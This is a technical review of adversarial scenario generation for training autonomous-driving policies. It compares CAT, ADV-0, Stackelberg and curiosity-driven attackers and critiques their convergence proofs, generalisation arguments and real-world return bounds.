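| One attacker, chosen by program | 13.3% | 78.6% | 29.9% |
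| Two attackers, chosen by program | 8.8% | 75.4% | 23.8% |
| Two attackers, chosen by kinetic field | 19.5% | 61.9% | 37.4% |

The two-attacker tests favour the program because it also chose the attackers in those tests. The results in ordinary traffic don't have this bias, and they show that the choice of vehicle matters a good deal. Training against two badly chosen attackers cut route completion by more than 12 percentage points and reduced crashes only slightly. The experiment has no fixed adversarial set, so it cannot show whether regenerating the paths contributed to the improvement.

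### A path that does not react, scored only by collision

Once CAT has selected a path, the adversary follows it to the end whatever the ego vehicle does. In the example, path B hits only one of the two stored runs, so if the policy drives as it did in the other, there is no crash. The adversary can't adjust its timing to hit an ego vehicle that brakes early, and it won't brake to avoid a collision that a real driver would avoid. Stoler and colleagues let the adversary follow its selected path until shortly before the moment of greatest expected danger, then hand control to a learned driver that reacts.

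They also changed how attacks are scored. A small network predicts how close the two cars will come and how far the attack will push the ego vehicle from its previous course, and the adversary takes the path with the highest combined score. An attack that forces an emergency swerve can score well without a collision, but CAT's formula gives it zero.

This matters because collision is only a proxy for low return. On a 60-metre route worth one point per metre, with CAT's 1-point penalty for hitting a vehicle, an attack that causes a crash after 55 metres leaves the ego vehicle with 54 points. An attack that blocks the road after 20 metres, so that the policy waits until time runs out, leaves it with 20. The blockage lowers the return far more, but CAT would choose the crash. Its derivation rules out blockages by assuming that the policy always reaches its destination unless it crashes. The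 mismatch is worse for attacks that force the ego vehicle off the road, for which the same reward function deducts 10 points.

The discount for late collisions corrects this a little, because an early crash leaves more of the route undriven. ADV-0 instead ranks candidates by estimated return, and it found attacks that make the ego vehicle stall at a junction or stray from its route without touching another car.

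## Training the adversary alongside the driving policy

As the driving policy learns to handle the paths that CAT's frozen model proposes, its remaining failures lie in manoeuvres to which the model assigns very low probability. If one of these had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a generator that drew 32 candidates at random would propose it in about one episode in 300, or about 35 times in a million training steps.

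ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, trains the forecasting model as well as the driving policy. It alternates between training the policy against a fixed generator and training the generator to propose paths that lower the current policy's return. The generator starts from DenseTNT, the same pretrained forecaster that CAT uses.

### Reweighting ordinary traffic by return

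ADV-0's adversary aims to lower the policy's whole return, not just to cause a collision. With no other aim, it would always pick the single most damaging path, however absurd. ADV-0 restrains it with a penalty based on KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far a probability distribution P departs from another distribution Q:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

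The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as P puts more weight on outcomes that are rare under Q. If P uses an outcome that Q rules out, it is infinite. ADV-0's ideal adversary picks the distribution of paths Y that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim P}\big[J(\pi,Y)\big]+\tau\,D_{KL}(P\,\|\,P_{prior})$$

where J is the policy's return and the temperature τ sets the price of departing from ordinary traffic. The solution reweights the traffic prior:

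$$P^*(Y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_{prior}(Y)\,e^{-J(\pi,Y)/\tau}$$

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Three candidate paths show the effect:

| Path | Traffic prior | Policy's return | Share at τ = 20 | Share at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60 | 44% | 7% |
| B | 30% | 50 | 36% | 27% |
| C | 10% | 40 | 20% | 66% |

In ordinary traffic the policy averages 55 points. Reweighting the traffic at τ = 20 lowers the average to 52.4, with a KL divergence of only 0.07. At τ = 5 the average is 44.1 and the divergence is 1.06. Always choosing path C would lower the average to 40, but with a divergence of 2.30. At τ = 5, the total, which the adversary minimizes, would be 40 + 5 × 2.30 = 51.5 for path C alone, compared with 44.1 + 5 × 1.06 = 49.4 for the mixture.

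When ADV-0 picks a path for a training episode, it weights the 32 candidates by exp(−J/τ) alone, whereas CAT also uses each path's prior probability. The forecasting model deliberately spaces its proposed destinations apart, so without the prior an unlikely path can count as much as a common one. Leaving out the prior would make no difference if the candidates were random draws from it, because common movements would then appear more often. In the example, leaving it out raises path C's share at τ = 5 from 66% to 87%.

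### Estimating return from stored runs

To estimate return without extra driving, ADV-0 overlays each candidate path on the ego vehicle's stored runs, as CAT does. If a scene has no stored runs yet, the policy first drives through it once in the recorded traffic.

For each pairing of candidate and stored run, the estimate adds one point per metre of progress and 10 points for arriving, and deducts 10 for a collision or for straying more than 10 metres from the lane. It stops counting at the first of these events. The candidate's estimated return is the average over the stored runs.

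The adversary's path affects this calculation only when the two cars overlap. The stored run never changes, so the estimate can't account for the ego vehicle braking and getting stuck. Unlike CAT's collision check, it measures how many points the ego vehicle loses by crashing early. On a 60-metre route, an undisturbed run earns 70 points, a run that ends in a collision after 55 metres earns 45, and one that ends after 20 metres earns 10. For a car travelling at 10 metres a second, CAT's discount would score the later collision at 0.58 and the earlier one at 0.82, a much smaller difference.

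Attacks chosen by this estimate still cause many failures without a collision. Against a policy that could react, 21% of them ended in a failure without a collision and 51% in a crash. When attacks were chosen by collision alone, those figures were 8% and 57%, and the policy's return was higher, at 34.6 compared with 29.9. A path that cuts across the ego vehicle's route early probably often forces a policy that can react to stop or swerve.

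The estimates put candidates in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true returns, where 1 would mean an identical order. When two candidates' true returns differed by more than five points, the estimates ordered them correctly 80% of the time. They identified the worst of the 32 candidates in 61% of cases and placed it among the four worst in 84%. A neural network trained to predict returns did slightly worse, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

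These errors had little effect on training. Policies trained with the estimates crashed in 24.0% of test episodes, compared with 23.7% for policies trained with returns from full simulation. Policies trained with an estimate that counted only collisions crashed in 27.0%.

### Learning from pairs of paths

To change what the generator proposes, ADV-0 uses preference learning, which trains a model on comparisons between two of its outputs instead of on a score for each. The particular form, direct preference optimisation, comes from work on language models, where people often supply the comparisons. In ADV-0 the policy's estimated return supplies them. Each round works as follows:

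1. The current generator proposes 32 paths in each of 32 scenes.
2. ADV-0 estimates the return of each path from the policy's latest stored runs.
3. It pairs up paths from the same scene and marks the one with the lower return as preferred. It keeps a pair only if the returns differ by more than five points and the paths by more than two metres.
4. It adjusts the generator to make the preferred paths more likely.

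The last step minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{G(Y_w)}{G_{ref}(Y_w)}-\log\frac{G(Y_l)}{G_{ref}(Y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where G is the generator in training, G_ref is a frozen copy of the original, Y_w is the preferred path and Y_l the other one. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls when G raises the probability of the preferred path, relative to the original model, by more than it raises the other's.

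This form avoids the constant Z, which nobody can compute over all possible paths. Z is the same for every path in a scene, so it cancels when the formula compares two of them. In the three-path example at τ = 5, the ratio of C's probability to A's under the ideal adversary should be e^(20/5), or about 55, times the ratio under the prior. At a given τ, calculating this factor requires only the two paths' returns.

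In practice, the generator matches the ideal adversary less closely. The match depends on a statistical model in which the path with the lower return is preferred only with some probability, set by the size of the gap between the two returns. ADV-0 always labels the lower-return path as preferred, whether the gap is 6 points or 30. The loss then keeps falling as the generator favours that path more strongly. A very small learning rate and short training rounds therefore probably do as much as the KL penalty to keep the generator near ordinary traffic.

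The labels go out of date as the policy learns. A path that used to cause a crash may become harmless, and the generator would then be training on an attack that no longer works. ADV-0 therefore relabels its candidates in every round. In a comparison using the TD3 learning algorithm, policies trained this way crashed in 25.5% of tests, compared with 37.8% for policies trained with pairs built only once, from the initial policy.

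Training made the generator produce rarer traffic. The share of its scenarios with a critically short time to collision rose from 54% to 69%, and the share with unusual patterns of movement rose from 14% to 25%. But most of the adversary's strength comes from selecting paths by return, which a frozen generator can also do. Against a trained policy, the pretrained generator caused crashes in 12% of scenes when it selected paths by its own probabilities and in 36% when it selected them by estimated return. Training the generator raised the rate to 41%. It also lengthened a million-step run from 4.5 hours to 5.9, compared with 4.0 hours for CAT.

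### How strictly to pick the worst attack

The researchers also varied the temperature used to select attacks, and τ = 0.1 gave the best policies of the values they tried. Near zero, the adversary always takes the path with the lowest estimated return, and policies did worse, probably because the attacks overwhelmed them early in training. At τ = 5.0, attack selection was too random to expose weaknesses consistently, and training resembled varying the traffic at random.

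These values are hard to reconcile with the published formula, which applies the temperature to returns measured in points. At τ = 0.1, a one-point difference would make the more damaging path about 22,000 times as likely, which is almost the same as always choosing the worst path. At τ = 5.0, the choice would still be far from random. In the tests against a reactive policy, the policy's return was about 16 points lower with the worst candidate than with a random one, which should make the worst candidate more than 20 times as likely as a typical one. Perhaps the returns were rescaled first. Either way, a setting of 0.1 won't necessarily carry over to a system with a different reward. The more general finding is that training against a moderately strict adversary produced better policies than training against the strictest one.

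### How two learners destabilise each other

When the driving policy and the adversary both learn, each one's problem changes whenever the other improves. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, this kind of training can fail to converge even in linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the simplest problems in control theory. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) shows that optimisers can also get stuck at points that are not equilibria, even on very simple objectives.

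One form of instability is cycling, as in the braking and swerving game, where the policy learns to beat the current attack and forgets how to handle the previous one. Continuing to train on old experience offers some protection. When ADV-0 trains a policy with an algorithm that reuses stored data, it limits how much data is stored so that recent attacks dominate but some earlier ones remain. The researchers argue that this mixture keeps the policy from overfitting to the latest pattern.

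An adversary can also collapse onto a single attack. Once it finds one that works, it gets more reward from repeating it than from searching for another, so the driving policy trains only against that attack. ADV-0 counters this by choosing attacks partly at random and discarding pairs of nearly identical paths.

The adversary can also be too strong too soon. If a policy early in training crashes whatever it does, it gets little information about which actions were better. ADV-0 and its version of CAT therefore increase the frequency and intensity of attacks on a schedule. Mei and colleagues instead used solvable attacks and selected them according to the policy's current ability, which let the policy reach a target crash rate in 40.6% fewer training steps.

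How quickly each side changes affects all three problems. Most methods alternate between training the adversary and training the driving policy. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) does this for unprotected left turns, to avoid overfitting to fixed attack patterns. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, treats simultaneous learning as alternation with very short phases. Simultaneous learning uses data more efficiently but can be less stable, and an adversary that changes too quickly can destabilise either approach.

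Researchers disagree about which side should get more updates. The survey reports that the adversary usually gets more, which brings it closer to the worst case before the policy responds. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) includes a version with three adversary updates for each policy update. The driving experiments of Niu and colleagues, described below, favour giving the policy more updates.

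### A convergence proof for an idealised game

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* proves that an idealised version of ADV-0 converges to a Nash equilibrium. The proof concerns a value function V, which assigns to each situation s the return that the policy can expect from there. Each round of training replaces V with an improved estimate:

$$(\mathcal{T}V)(s)=\max_{a}\left(-\tau\ln\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G_{ref}}\left[e^{-Q_V(s,a,Y)/\tau}\right]\right)$$

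Here Q_V is the immediate reward for action a plus γ times the value of the next situation. The discount factor γ is 0.99 in the experiments, so later rewards count slightly less. The expression in brackets is a soft minimum over the adversary's paths. In the three-path example at τ = 5, it equals 49.4, which is between the worst return of 40 and the average of 55.

If every return in a soft minimum changes by at most some amount, the soft minimum changes by no more than that amount. Taking the best action has the same property. The only other operation is multiplication by γ, which shrinks differences. Two different starting estimates V and U therefore move closer together with every round:

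$$\|\mathcal{T}V-\mathcal{T}U\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|V-U\|_\infty$$

With γ = 0.99, the largest difference between two estimates of V at least halves every 69 rounds. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated rounds converge to the same V from any starting point. This V corresponds to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty.

The proof assumes that the adversary reaches its ideal distribution over all possible paths in each round and that the policy then improves exactly. The real generator takes a few small steps using 32 candidates per scene, and the policy is a neural network with no guarantee of exact improvement. The return estimates should also rank the candidates correctly, but they misorder about one pair in five. The idealised game adds the KL penalty to the return the policy maximises, while the real policy trains on its ordinary driving reward. The researchers acknowledge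 these approximations.

The formula also differs from ADV-0 in when the adversary chooses. In the formula, the adversary chooses again at every time step, knowing the ego vehicle's action, while in ADV-0 it commits to one path before the episode starts. The theorem thus explains why the KL penalty is a sensible design, but it is little help in predicting whether a given training run will converge.

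The evidence that this training is stable is modest but favourable. In runs of two million steps, twice the usual length, none of five ADV-0 runs diverged. The runs with CAT and with ADV-0's generator frozen didn't diverge either, so letting the generator learn caused no visible harm, but these runs can't show whether it prevents instability. In preliminary experiments, an adversary trained from scratch by ordinary reinforcement learning failed to converge, and the researchers left such methods out of their comparison. The same paper derives a lower bound on the policy's return in real traffic, which weakens as the generator departs from the prior.

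### Making the driving policy the leader

Niu and colleagues used recorded highway traffic to compare several ways of training two learners. Their Stackelberg Driver Model is named after a type of game in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds. The driving policy is the leader, and the surrounding vehicles, which learn by reinforcement learning, are the followers.

Being the leader changes how the policy learns. An ordinary update asks how the return would change if the policy changed and the adversary stayed the same. The leader's update also includes the adversary's expected reply. With ψ for the adversary's parameters and θ for the policy's,

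$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{d\psi}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial\psi}$$

In the braking and swerving game, suppose the policy brakes half the time and half the attacks are cut-ins. The average return is 5 however often the policy brakes, so an ordinary update leaves the policy unchanged. But if the policy brakes more, an adversary that adapts will send more tailgaters, against which the policy earns 4.5, compared with 5.5 against cut-ins. The extra term accounts for this response and moves the policy towards less braking, and so towards the min-max solution of 40%. It also makes the calculation more complicated, because it needs second derivatives of the adversary's loss.

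The surrounding vehicles earn the negative of the policy's reward and lose points for hitting each other. As safeguards, Niu and colleagues pretrain the policy in ordinary traffic, update it more often than the adversary, and penalise attacks that are too hard for the current policy.

The table shows their results with six vehicles. "Ordinary traffic" means vehicles controlled by the SUMO simulator's standard rules. The last two columns give results for each adversary against a pretrained policy that no longer learns.

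| Training method | Trained policy's crash rate in ordinary traffic | Crashes that the adversary causes | Adversary's vehicles hit each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 12.4% | – | – |
| Simultaneous zero-sum game | 57.0% | 6.9% | 93.5% |
| Simple alternation | 61.5% | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| Adversary as leader | 80.3% | 16.5% | 72.9% |
| Stackelberg Driver Model | 15.7% | 33.2% | 56.4% |

Although the simpler methods alternated between training the adversary and the policy, they left the policy far worse at ordinary driving than it had been before adversarial training. Their adversaries mostly crashed into each other, which ended episodes before the policy could learn much from them.

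The Stackelberg Driver Model avoided this breakdown. Its policy crashed in 13.4% of episodes against the final adversary, compared with 33.2% for the pretrained policy. In ordinary traffic, however, it crashed slightly more often than a policy trained with no adversary. The gap was wider with two vehicles, where the crash rates were 10.3% and 3.4%, respectively.

In the two-vehicle tests, the ratio of policy updates to adversary updates also mattered. With five policy updates per adversary update, the policy crashed in 6.7% of episodes against its own adversary, compared with 50.4% when both were updated equally often. Part of this difference arose because the less frequently updated adversary was weaker, causing crashes in 20% of episodes against the pretrained policy instead of 54%. But the policy with more updates also did better in ordinary traffic, where both policies faced the same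 test, crashing in 10.3% of episodes compared with 14.3%. With six vehicles, the ratio made little difference.

The penalty on aggression is harder to interpret because it did not simply make the attacks milder in these experiments. It adds β times the policy's expected return to the adversary's objective. Since the adversary's reward already contains the negative of the policy's reward, β = 1 should roughly cancel any incentive to attack, and β = 2 should make the adversary helpful. Yet with six vehicles, the adversary trained at β = 1 was the most dangerous, causing crashes in 36.3% of episodes against the pretrained policy. Separate networks estimate the two returns, so the terms need not cancel exactly.

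### Rewarding the attacker for novelty

In *VCAT* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2024), the attacker is a second car at a junction, trained by reinforcement learning. It gets its main reward only when it causes a crash, so it has almost nothing to learn from if crashes are rare at first, and if it finds a weakness, it tends to exploit that one repeatedly. To keep the attacker from settling on a single attack, *VCAT* gives it a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

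VCAT first trains a network to estimate how well the situation is going for the ego vehicle, without using the driving policy's internals. This estimate directs the attacker towards situations where the policy is likely to do badly. The novelty bonus comes from two more networks, one with fixed random weights and another that learns to predict the first one's output. The prediction error is small in situations that have come up often and large in new ones, so it serves as the bonus.

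A 2025 conference version, *Vulnerability-aware and Curiosity-driven Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Policy for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, measures what each part contributes. The figures are the crash rates that the attacker achieved:

| Junction | Basic attacker | With the estimate of weakness | With the novelty bonus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing without signals | 21.6% | 22.2% | 83.4% |
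| Right turn with signals | 7.3% | 7.2% | 23.8% |
| Left turn with signals | 2.2% | 3.5% | 46.0% |

The estimate of weakness made almost no difference by itself, while the novelty bonus made the attacker three to thirteen times as effective as it was with the estimate alone. The bonus probably helped this much partly because the reward was sparse. An adversary such as ADV-0's, which gets a graded signal from the policy's return, depends less on a bonus to find its first successful attack.

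VCAT first trains the attacker against a frozen driving policy, then freezes the attacker and trains the policy, whereas ADV-0 trains the two alongside each other. VCAT's attacker still reacts to the ego vehicle within an episode, but it doesn't learn to exploit new weaknesses as the policy improves. Any protection against overfitting has to come from the variety of attacks it learned beforehand.

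Cai and colleagues tested the trained policies against a different generator. Policies trained with the curious attacker crashed in 4% to 6% of episodes. Policies trained with an attacker based on another learning algorithm, DDPG, crashed in 82% of episodes at the crossing, 16% at the right turn and 14% at the left turn. The DDPG attacker provided weak training because it had failed to learn effective attacks at two of the three junctions, including the crossing. The experiments did not include a policy trained against the curious attacker without its novelty bonus, so they don't isolate the bonus's effect on safety.

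## The argument that a shifting scenario distribution generalises better

CAT keeps its traffic model frozen and ADV-0 trains it, but the same reasoning motivates both. Zhang and colleagues warn that a policy trained on dangerous scenarios made in advance can overfit them and then fail when it meets an unknown hazard. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* adds that a policy's weaknesses move as it improves, so an unchanging source of traffic stops finding them. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

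1. A policy can memorise a finite set of scenarios instead of learning to drive.
2. As the policy improves, a fixed set produces fewer failures that it can learn from.
3. Regeneration keeps producing such failures.
4. The generated failures resemble the dangers that the policy will meet after training.
5. Therefore, a policy trained on regenerated scenarios handles unseen danger better than one trained on a fixed set.

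### Memorising a few hundred scenes

Log replay makes memorising possible because the other cars do the same thing on every pass. If the policy can recognise a scene from the shape of the junction, it can learn that a car will pull out on the left after three seconds, and it can brake before there is anything to react to, a habit that is useless on a new street.

Zhang and colleagues cite only a paper on bias detection in driving algorithms to support their warning about overfitting. Better evidence comes from video games. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) trained policies on 200 fixed levels of each game in Procgen, a collection of 16 simple games for studying generalisation. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the level from the network's internal representation of a single moment in a game. The classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing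 at random. Across games and training methods, policies with more information about the level in their representations tended to have a larger gap between their returns on training levels and on new ones, with a correlation of 0.6.

The same paper uses a formula that limits how large this gap can be:

$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{n}\,I}$$

Here n is the number of training levels, D is twice the largest possible return, and I is the mutual information between policy and level, which measures how closely the policy's behaviour depends on which level it is in. I reaches its maximum, the natural logarithm of n, when the policy behaves differently in every level. For driving scenes with returns of up to 70 points, D is 140. A policy that had memorised every scene could have a gap of up to 24 points with 400 scenes, 6 points with 10,000 and 2 points with 100,000.

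A large enough fixed set should therefore make memorisation harmless, if the training and test scenes come from the same source. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trained policies on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 Waymo scenarios and found no significant difference between training and test performance with 10,000 or more. With 10,000 training scenarios, the policy reached its goal in 99.81% of 10,000 unseen scenarios and collided in 0.44%.

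However, those policies learned by self-play, in which copies of the policy also drive the other cars. The maps, starting positions and goals were fixed, but the traffic changed as the policy did. The result shows that thousands of different places prevent memorisation, but not whether thousands of fixed dangerous movements by other cars would also prevent it.

The worry about memorising is reasonable for the usual test bench, but it arises partly because that bench has only 400 scenes. Training on more of the Waymo dataset might provide some of the benefit that researchers attribute to regenerating scenarios.

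### Running out of useful failures

GRPO, one of six learning algorithms in the ADV-0 experiments, illustrates the second premise. It runs the policy six times from the same starting point and reinforces the actions taken in the runs that turned out better than the others. To learn how to avoid a crash, it needs a mixed group, in which some runs crash and others don't. If each run has a 40% chance of a crash, 95% of groups are mixed. If the chance is 2%, only 11% are mixed, and nearly all the rest contain six clean runs, from which the policy can learn only about small differences in progress and speed.

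A fixed library doesn't have to present its scenarios equally often, though. If the policy still struggles with 20 scenarios out of 400, a sampler can devote half the training to them. One widely used sampler scores each scenario by its value loss, the error in the network's prediction of its own return, and picks scenarios with a large error more often.

In the Procgen experiments, repeating a few hard scenarios reduced memorisation, lowering the classifier's accuracy from 49% to 35%. Garcin and colleagues explain that a network can predict the return in every level exactly only if it can tell the levels apart. A very small error is therefore a sign that the network has begun to memorise a level, and the sampler then chooses that level less often. The method isn't dependable, since in 3 of the 16 games it didn't improve performance on new levels and did worse on the training levels.

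Once the policy can solve every scenario in the library, changing how scenarios are sampled cannot produce more failures. How soon that happens depends on the library's size and difficulty, so the second premise is strongest for small libraries and long training runs.

A generator can become outdated too. In the ADV-0 experiments, policies trained with a generator that had learned only against the initial policy crashed more often than those trained with an untrained generator (37.8% compared with 31.4%), although they completed slightly more of their routes (71.8% compared with 69.0%). The trained generator probably targeted weaknesses that the policy soon lost.

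### The limits of what a generator can propose

ADV-0 plots how likely the adversary's paths were at different stages of training. The paths became less likely as the driving policy improved. ADV-0 takes this as a sign that the adversary kept targeting the policy's weaknesses as they shifted to rarer traffic situations.

The paths could equally well have become rarer for another reason. A generator trained to lower the driving policy's return would probably drift towards unusual paths for a while even if the policy had stopped learning. Training the same generator against a frozen policy would distinguish the two explanations, because only this drift could then make the paths rarer.

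The traffic model is a more basic limit. CAT and ADV-0 both change the path of one vehicle on a recorded road, leaving the first second fixed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their adversaries include no pedestrians or cyclists, and that 500 scenes can't cover every situation that leads to accidents. Training the generator doesn't remove these limits. It can make a rare path common, but the KL penalty rules out any path to which the original model assigns zero probability. The generator also learns only from the 32 candidates it proposes in a scene, so it can't learn from a failure that none of them causes. The ADV-0 paper acknowledges this limitation in its appendix.

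Regeneration therefore keeps supplying failures, but in all of them a car takes a surprising path through one of a few hundred known places. A varied, hand-built fixed set could include a child running out from behind a parked van, or a ladder lying in the lane. It could prepare the policy for dangers like these better than a generator that adapts within a narrow range.

### Generated failures and real ones

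Less memorising doesn't always mean better performance. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (Garcin and Guo, 2023) compared methods that choose among fixed levels with methods that generate new ones for the current policy. Generating levels weakened the link between policy and level more than sampling from a fixed set did, but the policies performed worse on the target levels because the generated levels had moved the training distribution too far away.

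This result shows that the first three premises can be true while the conclusion is false. A policy can stop memorising and receive a steady supply of new failures, yet learn to handle the wrong things. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise.

In the later paper, DRED, Garcin and colleagues address this problem by training a generative model on the starting levels and using it to produce similar ones. They then sample adaptively from the starting and generated levels together. In a grid navigation task that they designed to expose the problem, their policies earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method on new levels, and two to three times as much on harder versions of the task.

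The traffic prior in CAT and ADV-0 has a similar role in keeping the adversary's movements close to those of recorded drivers. But even if each movement is plausible, some may occur far more or less often than they do in real traffic. The adversary favours paths that the current policy handles badly, even if real drivers rarely take them. If most real accidents happen in other ways, the policy trains mainly on situations that cause few of them. The prior may not even guarantee plausible movement. According to *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, methods that search aggressively for collisions, including CAT, can produce cars that spin in place or make impossible turns.

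### Forgetting earlier dangers

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also requires the policy to retain what it learned. A fixed set repeats every scenario throughout training, whereas regeneration removes an attack once the policy can handle it. The policy then no longer trains on that attack and can forget how to respond, as in the braking and swerving game.

An adversary can correct forgetting if it can still produce the old attack. Suppose a policy learns to yield to cut-ins, and CAT moves on to cars that brake suddenly. If the policy later starts to mishandle cut-ins, they will again collide with the policy's stored runs, and CAT will choose them again. A frozen generator is safer in this respect than one that keeps learning, which may by then have made cut-ins so unlikely that none of its 32 candidates is one.

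Researchers use several safeguards. The sampler in the Procgen experiments draws levels from a mixture:

$$P=(1-\rho)\,P_{score}+\rho\,P_{stale}$$

P_score favours levels with a high value loss, and P_stale favours levels that have not been used recently. The constant ρ sets the balance between them, so a level that the policy has mastered is still replayed occasionally. A generator that doesn't store its old attacks has no equivalent way to replay them. The preset attack schedule in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* is partly meant to prevent the policy from failing in normal driving.

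Stored driving data also offers some protection with algorithms such as TD3, but GRPO and another common algorithm, PPO, discard each batch after learning from it. If forgetting ordinary driving were a serious problem in ADV-0, it should be clearest with these two, but neither crashed more often in unaltered test scenes than when trained on recordings alone. The PPO policy trained with ADV-0 crashed in 19.3% of episodes, compared with 22.9% for the one trained on recordings. For GRPO, the figures were 17.7% and 18.0%. In the highway experiments of Niu and colleagues, however, simpler forms of adversarial training ruined ordinary driving.

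Whether a policy has forgotten earlier attacks is harder to measure. A direct test would be to save attacks from early in training and run the final policy through them. The ADV-0 experiments include only a rough substitute, which is testing policies against CAT. CAT uses the same pretrained traffic model that ADV-0's generator starts from, so its attacks should resemble ADV-0's early ones. Policies fully trained with ADV-0 crashed in 27.1% of tests against CAT, compared with 31.3% for policies trained with CAT. This suggests that the ADV-0 policies had not forgotten much, although CAT chooses its test attacks against the final policy instead of repeating the old ones.

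### ADV-0's lower bound on real-world return

The ADV-0 paper also offers a mathematical reason to expect that success against the adversary carries over to real roads. Its theorem gives a lower bound on the policy's return in real traffic:

$$J(\pi,\text{real})\;\ge\;J(\pi,\text{adversary})-\frac{\gamma\,V_{max}\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{D_{KL}(G\,\|\,G_{ref})}$$

As before, G is the generator, G_ref is the original traffic model and γ is the discount factor. V_max is the highest value any situation can have. The KL divergence is an average over scenes.

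The proof compares the same policy in two kinds of traffic. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. At each time step, the expected value of the next situation can differ between the two kinds of traffic by at most 2V_max times this distance. Summing the discounted differences over all future steps multiplies this bound by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

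The subtracted term is very large under the paper's settings. The paper defines V_max as the largest reward in one time step divided by 1 − γ. Arriving earns 10 points in a single step, so with γ = 0.99, V_max is at least 1,000. The paper's closest figure for the divergence is a "KL drift" of 0.27 after two million training steps. The paper doesn't define KL drift and reports 0.11 for CAT, whose generator never changes, so the figure may measure something else. A more generous calculation sets V_max at 50, close to the returns that policies earn, and the divergence at 0.01.

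| Inputs | V_max | KL divergence | Points subtracted | Divergence at which the bound subtracts 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the paper | 1,000 | 0.27 | about 73,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| More generous | 50 | 0.01 | about 700 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Policies trained with ADV-0 get an average return of 44.6 against its adversary. Even with the generous inputs, the theorem guarantees only that their return in real traffic is above about −655. A policy that crashed immediately would get a return of about −10, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any policy.

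The paper derives a similar limit on safety cost, which counts violations such as crashes. With a cost of 1 per violation and a divergence of 0.01, the limit is 1,400 above the cost measured against the adversary. In the experiments, the average cost per episode was between 0.5 and 0.7.

#### Tighter versions of the bound

Much of this weakness comes from the method of proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the standard proof of such results overestimates how errors accumulate. It allows the two models to disagree about the same share of probability again at every step, until the total exceeds 100%. Their own bound is the tightest possible for this kind of problem. If the rewards are never negative and the two models agree about them, the largest difference in value is

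$$V_{max}\,\frac{\gamma d}{1-\gamma+\gamma d}$$

where d is the total variation distance at each step. With V_max at 50 and a KL divergence of 0.01, d is at most 0.071 and the difference is at most 44 points. That is far better than 700, but it still removes almost all of a 44.6-point return. Keeping the difference to 5 points would require a divergence of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

The calculation is simpler for ADV-0 because its adversary chooses one path before the episode starts, so the two kinds of traffic differ in a single choice instead of at every step. If returns range from −10 to 70 points, the average returns can differ by at most 80 times the total variation distance between the two distributions of paths. A KL divergence of 0.01 then lowers the average return by at most 5.7 points, and one of 0.27 lowers it by at most 29. If the average starts at 44.6, the guaranteed return would be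 about 39 points in the first case and 15 in the second. The guarantee can therefore be useful if the generator stays close to the prior and the prior matches real traffic.

#### Real traffic and the traffic prior

The proof assumes that traffic from the pretrained model is an accurate substitute for real traffic, on the grounds that the model learned from a large collection of recordings. Later in the appendix, the researchers assume only that real traffic lies within some limited distance of the prior. They conclude that the theorem also covers rare, critical events on real roads.

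The formula doesn't support that conclusion, because it has no term for the distance between real traffic and the prior. For dangerous traffic, this distance is very large. Suppose the prior gives a type of near-crash a probability of 1 in 10,000. Traffic consisting only of such near-crashes has a KL divergence from the prior of ln 10,000, or 9.2, and a total variation distance of 0.9999 out of a possible 1, which is too far for any bound of this kind to guarantee anything.

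The theorem is therefore about average return in ordinary traffic, where danger is rare. Ma and colleagues pointed out that such an average can stay high even if the policy fails badly in rare cases. The argument for regeneration is about those cases.

#### Fixed and moving adversaries

The theorem applies to any policy and any generator, however they were trained, so even a much tighter version wouldn't show that a moving adversary is better than a fixed one. A generator that was trained once and then frozen would get the same guarantee as one that kept learning, as long as the policy's return and the KL divergence were the same.

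With no adversary, the generator is the traffic prior itself, so the KL divergence and the term subtracted in the bound are both zero. Under the proof's assumption, the policy's return in this traffic equals its return in the real world. An adversary weakens the bound for any given policy, because it lowers the return and increases the subtracted term. Adversarial training can still help if it leads to a better policy, but the theorem doesn't address how policies learn.

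The theorem does support the KL penalty, because an adversary that stays close to ordinary traffic gives more reliable information about how the policy would perform there.

### The gap between training and test performance

ADV-0 also tests for overfitting by comparing the policy's performance on training and test scenes across different training budgets. The gap narrowed when the generator learned. ADV-0 attributes this to the variety of failures that a learning generator finds, which makes it harder for the policy to overfit a limited number of scenes.

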